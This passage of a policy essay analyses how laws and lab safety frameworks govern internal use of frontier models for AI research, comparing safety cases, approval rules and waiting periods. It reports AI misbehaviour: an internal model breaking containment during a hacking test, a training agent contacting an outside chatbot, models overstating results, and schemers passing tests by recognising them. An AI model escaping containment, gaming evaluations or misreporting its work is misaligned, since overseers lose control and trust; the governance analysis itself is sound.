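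Transparency is also limited, because the internal-use summaries and incident reports are both exempt from California's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters 2025), but the provision that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. Kwon and Casper add that officials have no independent way to check a summary, and that California keeps no register of the companies the law covers. New York's similar RAISE Act creates a register, but it lists developers and not their internal models. California's law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and such reports may be the state's best chance of finding out that a summary is wrong.

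### Which changes call for a new assessment

Both laws mostly let the company decide when a model has changed enough to need reassessment. SB 53 requires the company's framework to explain how it determines that a model has been "substantially modified". But the resulting disclosures apply only when a model is released to outsiders, so changes to a purely internal model require no separate filing. Kwon and Casper warn that daily fine-tuning by staff could make a system's last assessment outdated without any single change looking important.

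The European Code tracks changes to a model more closely. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires new evaluations when the computing power used to train or run the model, or the tools and permissions it has, cross certain thresholds. Signatories must update the Model Report when capabilities change materially, or when they have reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" their earlier case for the model's safety. This suits AI research better, because a new permission can matter more than new training. A model that could only suggest code becomes much riskier if it can launch large training runs unattended, even though the model itself is the same. However, the company judges what is material, and the AI Office relies on what the company tells it.

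Regulators could instead base the trigger on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. Kwon and Casper consider this well targeted but hard to verify. They also suggest requiring a company to comply once the total computing power it uses to run a model reaches a threshold. That is easier to measure, but a company could reach the threshold on harmless work, or do something dangerous well below it. Neither approach deals fully with small changes that add up, so a rule could also require the company to compare each version with the last one it assessed and keep a log of changes that an inspector could read.

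### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 31 January 2027. The next day it gives the model to its researchers in San Francisco and Dublin, who use it for AI research until 31 May. The company then retires the model without releasing it. The company is large enough for both laws to apply, has signed the European Code and sends its California summaries at the end of each quarter.

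| Date | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code, if they cover the model |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Have a published framework that applies to the model | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| 1 February | Carry out any review that the framework prescribes before extensive internal use, with nothing to file | Find the risks acceptable before use begins, and provide the Model Report |
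| 31 March | Send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use | No fixed filing |
| Any day of use | Report a critical incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents, and update the Model Report after a material change |
| 31 May | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 June | Send the next summary | No fixed filing |

California might not hear of the model until 31 March, after two months of use, and the summary wouldn't have to name it. If the researchers had received the model on 1 April, the state might not have heard of it for three months. If the developer kept the model internal, it would never have to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires on release.

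The EU requirements are much less certain. If Recital 97 exempts the model as part of a purely internal process, the Act does not cover it. The Act probably would not cover it either if the company kept both the model and its results out of Dublin and the rest of the EU. On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers the model from the moment the Dublin staff get access. The AI Office could then examine the Model Report, demand access to the model and open proceedings. The company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission could impose a fine. The researchers could keep using the model in the meantime unless the Commission ordered interim measures.

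## Company assessments before staff may use a new model

The European and Californian laws both rely on safety policies that companies write themselves. Twelve AI companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly uses them to hold the companies to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies a common commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. A company that keeps this commitment already has something like an approval requirement, except that its own executives give the approval.

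### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have capability thresholds for AI research, as well as for dangers such as biological weapons. The table lists the AI research thresholds and the date of the policy version each comes from.

| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | At High, stronger security. At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
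| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI progress has sped up substantially because of the model, or the model can do the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal deployment | Internal governance councils |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | The model can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI | A published report on the risks and the safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

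Some of these thresholds describe what a model could do. Others, including Google DeepMind's first threshold and the "fifth of the time" test in OpenAI's Critical level, describe what has already happened to the pace of research. Nobody can measure these two until staff have used the model for a while, so they can't help a company decide whether to approve a new model for staff use, though they can help it decide whether to stop.

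Anthropic's policy of May 2025 partly avoided this problem by also counting projections. Its threshold would be met if effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. But projecting that growth for a new model requires guessing how much the model will help researchers, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out.

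OpenAI's two levels are also far apart. A model could double or triple the speed of research, and the framework would still require only better security for this category. The thresholds are described loosely enough that informed people can disagree about whether a model has reached one, as METR and Anthropic did over the early warning threshold and the mid-July models.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This resembles the internal oversight that Apollo wanted, but its weakness is that the leaders who receive the recommendation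 are also responsible for the company's competitive position.

The policies reflect this pressure from less careful rivals. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier promise to pause on its own if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, and now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But nobody can hold a company for long to a permission rule that it can rewrite.

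OpenAI has already had to apply its highest risk level, Critical, though for cybersecurity and not for AI research. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold. The company's 2025 framework had deferred specifying the safeguards for that level, so OpenAI measured the danger, decided what safeguards were sufficient and judged whether Astra had them. A licensing authority would at least take over judging whether a model had sufficient safeguards, and would probably also decide what counted as sufficient.

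OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document for complying with the law, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It includes no such estimate for faster research, which would presumably count only if it made one of those harms more likely.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer to an approval procedure for internal use. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. If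 the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release.

In the first of these moves, employees go from using the model in isolated research environments to using it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, staff test the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Replays are a sensible choice because they resemble the work the model is about to do. However, they can't include tasks that earlier models were too weak to attempt, which are the tasks staff will most want the new model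 to do.

For AI research, the review may come too late, because the research stage includes use of the model as well as training and testing. 日本時事新聞 cites the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, as an example of a research-stage project. If agents can do that in isolation, they can presumably also look for better training algorithms there, before anyone has reviewed the model for staff use. A permission rule modelled on OpenAI's stages would therefore have to specify which research-stage work needs approval.

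The Hugging Face incident shows the same gap. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it broke out during a test of its hacking abilities. A review before ordinary staff use would not have prevented this, because the model had not yet reached that stage.

Outside testing often happens even later. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders had finished testing for scheming, hacking ability and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment. Another said that its outside safety tests finished only afterwards. In OpenAI's 2026 document, third-party testing of its most capable models comes before public release, so the earlier decision about staff use appears to rest mostly on the company's own tests.

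### The two pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest model it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run. It was concerned that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent in training had found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.

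The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work when it is worried, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of concerns about AI research itself. Hacking ability and a breach of containment prompted them, and employees could presumably continue their research with the models they already had. OpenAI also decided when to resume. Under an approval requirement, someone else would have made that decision, and the pause might have been longer or shorter than eleven days.

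OpenAI says that pausing was costly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, ask for rules that would apply to every leading developer. At each of a series of capability thresholds, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman do not say where the threshold should lie or what would count as passing.

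### Safety cases

In a safety case for letting a new model write and launch training runs, a company might argue that the model is incapable of serious sabotage, that monitoring would catch any attempt, or that the model has no inclination to try. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them. The first argument is enough for weak models, but it stops working as models improve. The company then has to rely on the other two, which are much harder to establish.

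In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than a check before staff use, saying that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody predicted. Its guidelines, a first draft of what a regulator might ask for, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

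### Anthropic's practice and Amodei's proposal

Anthropic has delayed internal use of a frontier model for an assessment at least once. In early 2026, it ran a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff widespread access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card. The review came at the right time, but a day is only long enough to run prepared tests, not to see how a model behaves over weeks of work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) adds that more capable models have problems that short tests are worse at finding, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents. Anthropic has since said it will try a 14-day wait.

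Anthropic's fuller assessments come in the risk reports introduced by version 3.0 of its policy, which can cover unreleased models. The first ran to more than 100 pages. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report includes a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Testing only the released models would have suggested that this ability had declined slightly. The report described the situation on 15 July, so it recorded what the company was already using and was not a request for approval to start.

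The quality of such reports varies a lot. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined whether companies had considered that a model might acquire bad goals during use, for example through its memory, and that these goals might then spread. Of the reports it examined, only Anthropic's on Mythos discussed this explicitly. The omission matters for internal use because a company could test a model carefully on its first day and miss a problem that develops in its third week. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 had no substantive analysis of loss of control, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave considerably more evidence and Meta's report on Muse Spark combined its evidence into an overall judgement.

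In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Dario Amodei proposes requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents that they attribute to the model. The assessment would come at the start of internal use, whereas California's law requires summaries every three months and Anthropic's own reports are retrospective.

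By itself, this would still require a company to assess a model but not to obtain permission to use it. Amodei would add mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, and would let the government block an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. This would be a veto rather than an approval requirement, because the company could go ahead if the government did nothing.

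Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but thinks the practices Anthropic holds up as an example to the industry are badly inadequate. Liability would give a company some reason to look for problems that the required assessment didn't cover. It would do less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

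### Whether capability tests can support the decision

A threshold works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Three sets of results from 2026 give quite different impressions of how good models are at AI research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task and both had prior exposure to the method.

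The comparison with a human result gives the score a clear meaning. But the test doesn't stay useful for long, as the newer models' results showed. Once a method is public, later models may learn it in training, and the testers have to find another. One method is also a small sample, and a budget of thousands of dollars is tiny next to what a company could spend on running a large number of agents. So a low score can't show that the company's own researchers would get little from the model.

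Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the answers were not in the models' training data. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Experts can catch a poor argument that an automatic score would miss. However, two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own.

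The engineering may be the more important finding for a permission rule. If a company's researchers choose the questions and judge the answers, an agent that reliably does the rest could speed them up enormously, even if it fails both of these tests and can't write an acceptable paper alone.

METR's results look much more impressive. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports models' time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

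A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that a company can leave it alone for 27 hours. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues were testing, such as deciding what is worth trying. METR does find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but those measurements are less certain. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six, so a threshold that looked distant in one half-yearly report could have been passed by the next.

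The results suggest that a rule triggered by full automation would take effect late. Models still failed to invent methods or finish good papers in the same year that METR judged that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. A rule triggered by that doubling would have taken effect, but only after months of the use it was meant to control. A lower threshold, based on how much engineering a model can take over, would give more warning but would also cover many models that turn out to be harmless.

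In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, which matters for safety cases too. As companies hand more of their research to models, they will be tempted to have models also run the safety tests and draft the reports. A reviewer would then need to see the raw results as well as the reports.

### The case against approval by safety case

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, opposes relying on safety cases to slow it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule that would require a company to argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to halt development until it addressed their concerns. This rule is stricter than anything companies do now, so the objections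 apply even more strongly to a company that approves its own case.

Westover first imagines a perfect test of whether a deployment would directly cause harm. Even this would be a poor basis for deciding how fast to proceed, because deployment is not the only danger. Spies could steal the recipe for a powerful model that a company had never deployed. Waiting to stop until just before the danger point also leaves no margin if the measures for slowing down work less well than expected. And governments would find it harder to coordinate around a promise to stop at some unknown future date than around a company that had already visibly slowed down.

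Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks there is a one in five chance that a new model is scheming, and wants to get this below one in a hundred. The odds in the model's favour have to rise from 4 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the evidence must be about 25 times more likely to come from an honest model than from a schemer. A test that all honest models and half of schemers pass supplies only a factor of 2, which lowers the chance of scheming to 11%. Five such tests would be enough if they were independent, since 2⁵ is 32. But they are not independent if a schemer passes them all by recognising that they are tests.

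With evidence this weak, Westover expects commercial pressure to determine whether a model is approved. Auditors would find no proof of danger, companies would insist on continuing, and dangerous models would go into use with official approval. Vague standards would also let regulators favour one company over another, and a company that needs a clean record might avoid the tests most likely to reveal problems. A lesser worry for Westover is that the process could pause development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

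As a stopgap, Westover would prefer rules that don't require judging each model, such as limits on the computing power used for AI research or a minimum age for the models that do it. Officials could apply these rules today, without waiting for a science of risk assessment.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal deployment over moving computing power away from research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. Such a system is attractive because it can respond to what assessors find. If a model is caught sabotaging its successor, an assessment can keep it out of use for as long as necessary, whereas a fixed delay would let it start work as soon as a model with no record of misconduct.

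Some of Westover's objections also apply only to a narrow version of the rule. An authority could require safety cases to cover theft, and Amodei's proposed assessments include security. It could also set its threshold well short of the cliff. If nobody can yet make a convincing case for a very capable model, an authority that puts the burden of proof on the company should refuse permission, which would produce the slowdown Westover wants. Assessors can also act on clear evidence of danger without being able to prove that a model is safe.

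The remaining difficulty is that an authority might not keep refusing. To turn down every application for a year because the science is immature, officials would have to resist pressure from the companies, their investors and anyone worried about China, with no failed test to point to. A legislature could settle that argument in advance by writing a delay or a cap into law. The pressure to approve seems to be the strongest reason not to depend on safety cases alone, and it applies even more to executives who assess their own models.

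The two camps disagree less about what to enact than the title of Westover's essay suggests. Lifland, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, supports Amodei's compulsory assessments and the power to block internal deployments. Lifland expects contested judgement calls however the law is written, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

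## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve its successors until a set time after the model finishes training. The length of the delay doesn't depend on the model's test results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes writing such a rule into US law, and Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period itself.

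### What Amodei proposes

One of the essay's five principles for a law on frontier AI is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The passage, which Lifland quotes, suggests that a company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Three of the other principles cover risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. The last would block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

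Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The reason for wanting one comes from an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Self-improvement ranges from routine coding help to a model that builds its successor alone, and Amodei offers the wait as a way to draw a line between those extremes.

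Suppose a company subject to a 60-day rule finishes training a model on 1 March. Its researchers keep using the previous model. Staff can test the new one and use it for work unrelated to improving models. On 30 April they may start using it for AI research without asking for permission.

This last step is the main difference from an approval requirement. The wait is more like the 30 days that the Food and Drug Administration has to object to a drug trial. It is most useful when combined with Amodei's other principles. Embedded evaluators would have two or three months to examine the model, and the government could block its use if they found something bad. With only a waiting period, a company could leave the model idle for 60 days and learn nothing about it.

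The proposal's wording can be read as letting the agency extend the wait for a particular model as often as it likes, or as only letting it change the standard period for everyone, which would keep the rule a fixed delay. The first reading would bring the rule much closer to a licence, because the company would effectively need the agency's agreement. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei suggests that Congress could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted.

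A law would also have to specify which earlier model a new one is compared with when deciding whether it is significantly more capable. Ten updates that each improve a model by 5% make it 63% better in total, but if the company compares each update only with the one before, perhaps none of them triggers a wait. elifland and romeo, who call this kind of rule a deployment lag, give a definition that avoids this problem. A company could use a model for AI research only if it is at least X months old, or if it is no more capable than the models the company had trained X months ago. The second option would also let a company repair or retrain an old model without starting a new wait.

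The rule also needs to define carefully when the waiting period starts. If it ignored snapshots from before the end of training, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic gave its staff, a company could do research with a late snapshot and then wait 60 days before using the nearly identical finished model.

elifland and romeo distinguish lags that cover only internal use from "uniform" ones that also cover external use. Under an internal-only rule, a company could start selling its new model on the first day, and a competitor could buy access and use it for AI research while the company that built it was still waiting. Amodei's wording restricts what the model may be used for without specifying who is using it, so it might cover competitors as well.

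Whichever version a legislature chose, someone would have to check compliance. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this would require audited accounts of how the company uses its computing power, because otherwise the company could run the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

### Anthropic's 14-day trial and its other delays

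Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security teams may use the model in the meantime, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The announcement came only weeks after Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

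Anthropic's trigger differs from the one proposed for the law, and Anthropic decides which models meet it. Its trigger could be broader, because even a small advance could count as advancing the frontier. But if "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, a large improvement that only caught up with a competitor would not count.

A two-week waiting period is a big improvement on Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, because assessors could watch the model carry out tasks that last for days. Problems that take longer to emerge might still appear only once the model is working on its successor.

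The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to tighten security around the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

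Press coverage sometimes conflated the measures. CyberScoop described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release and its use by employees. The other reports, including *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), described a model whose pretraining had not begun.

Anthropic also held back finished models, in separate decisions. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The limit on staff use is an interesting precedent for rules on internal use because it was tied to safety work rather than a number of days.

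Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards from the teams that make its models more capable, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Over the same period, it fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own computer systems.

However, the pretraining delay probably slows AI progress very little. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November. In Lifland's modelling, the wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The extra security work could still make the six-week delay well worth it.

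### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days of progress

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose research runs at 1.6 times its unaided speed with the old model and would run at 2.0 times with the new one. In a 60-day wait, the company completes as much research as it would have done in 60 × 1.6 = 96 days without AI. With the new model, it would have completed 60 × 2.0 = 120 days' worth. The missing 24 days' worth takes 12 days to complete at the new speed, so the 60-day wait delays the company's research by 12 days.

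In general, the delay equals the length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed), so for a given wait it depends only on the ratio of the two speeds.

| Research speed with the old model | Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times unaided | 2.0 times unaided | About 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
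| 5 times unaided | 10 times unaided | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A waiting period delays research only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and more when models are improving in great leaps. This is a fairly attractive feature of the rule, because slowing research would be most useful when models are improving that fast. The delay can never exceed the waiting period itself, and would get close to it only if the old model were almost useless compared with the new one.

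Today's speedups allow a tighter limit on how far a waiting period could set a company back. Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment of Anthropic as implying that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If a company with that speedup lost *all* its AI help for 60 days, it would fall behind by 60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.7), or about 25 days. A waiting period takes away only the newest model, so it must set the company back by less than that.

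The limit may be lower still. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Some of the resulting progress comes from the extra computing power. Tadepalli calculates that counting that contribution separately lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's rough guess of 80% to less than half. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would then account for a speedup of at most about 1.4 times, and losing all AI help for 60 days would set research back by less than 18 days.

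Each new model brings another wait, and the delays add up. If four models in a row each doubled the speed of research, a 60-day waiting period would delay research by 30 days each time, or 120 days in total. That is half of the 240 days the company would spend waiting.

Smaller, more frequent improvements would make the total delay somewhat larger. The same 16-fold increase in speed could come in eight steps of about 1.41-fold each. Each wait would delay research by about 18 days, and all eight would delay it by about 141. For a steady stream of tiny improvements, the total delay is roughly the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the overall increase in speed, which here is 60 × 2.77, or 166 days. This is a decent approximation only if research doesn't speed up much within a single wait. A company making improvements that often would have several waits running at once,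 so its researchers would, in effect, always be using the model from two months earlier.

### Estimates of the total delay

Two groups have estimated the effect of repeated waits using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI's contribution to AI research feeds back into better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks at the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland looked at two earlier milestones, AI that could do nearly all white-collar work and AI that could take over all of a company's AI research. Lifland and colleagues define the latter as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

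| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, from 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, from 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, from 60 days | Gould and Bostock |

The figures differ mainly because they are for different milestones. A company would go through more new models, and therefore more waits, before reaching superintelligence than before automating its own research. This is why each row shows a longer delay than the one above it, except for the top of Lifland's five-month range, which presumably corresponds to the 90-day wait. The two analyses may also have used different settings.

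Gould and Bostock's results imply that longer waits have diminishing returns. Each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, while each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. A likely reason is that a longer wait slows model improvement. A 60-day-old model is then less outdated than it would be if progress continued at full speed, so researchers lose less by having to use it.

Since both analyses rely on the same simulation, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If the simulation overstates how much each new model helps with research, it also overstates the value of waiting. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide distributions, so the true delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

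Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, and Congress would have had to pass it within weeks of the essay to meet that start date. A later start would leave fewer new models for the rule to delay. The 14-day estimates also assume that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the takeoff.

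Even on these assumptions, the proposal would gain much less time than Amodei has hoped for. In the September essay, he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. If the effect of a 60-day wait scaled up in proportion, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and diminishing returns would make the required wait longer. The agency could in theory require that, since Amodei would let it extend the wait substantially.

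A cap on computing power for AI research might achieve more than a waiting period. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. But elifland and romeo consider the two rules close enough in value that campaigners should favour one if it turns out to be much more feasible. Ideally, they would have both, with the cap slowing research immediately and the waiting period bringing longer-term benefits.

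A 60-day rule also gives evaluators the full 60 days to study each new model before it can influence its successors, however much research the old model does in the meantime. If the new model were sabotaging its work, finding this out in time would matter far more than the 12 days of lost progress. The estimates in the table don't include this benefit, which would depend on how evaluators used the time and whether anybody acted on their findings.

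### The dispute over starting with 14 days

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait is almost too small to discuss. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, the waits would give everyone 84 extra days of life. He deliberately favors Anthropic by assuming that no progress happens during the waits. He also suspects that six generations may be far too many.

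Allowing research to continue makes the result worse. If each generation doubled the speed of research, each wait would cause a delay of 7 days, for a total of 42 days across all six. That is close to Gould and Bostock's 37 days, but the match is partly luck because Häggström picked the number of generations for the sake of argument.

After the September essay, Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the numbers in the second essay, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

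Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt it alone. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the two numbers to commercial pressure, since AI companies have to balance safety against investors who want new models quickly. Some critics go further and want a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters called for one outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

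Amodei defends the 14-day wait only as a first step. According to The Straits Times, he said the period may grow, and that even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. That is true, but the model can still start two weeks later, and its predecessor will have been working on the same research in the meantime.

In the essay, Amodei also argues against stopping altogether. Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, and that it would be undesirable even if it were feasible, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are so large, and it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei also expects good practices at one company to spread to others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the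 companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

It is hard to predict whether competitors would copy a waiting period to attract recruits. Copying it would slow their research, a bigger sacrifice than most practices that attract recruits require. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

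The trial has some value even if nobody copies it. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait and thinks many years of slowdown are needed, still calls the 14-day version "non-negligible" and welcomes the practice it provides. Anthropic will learn how often researchers ask for exceptions and whether managers can separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. A legislature could use these findings if Anthropic publishes them.

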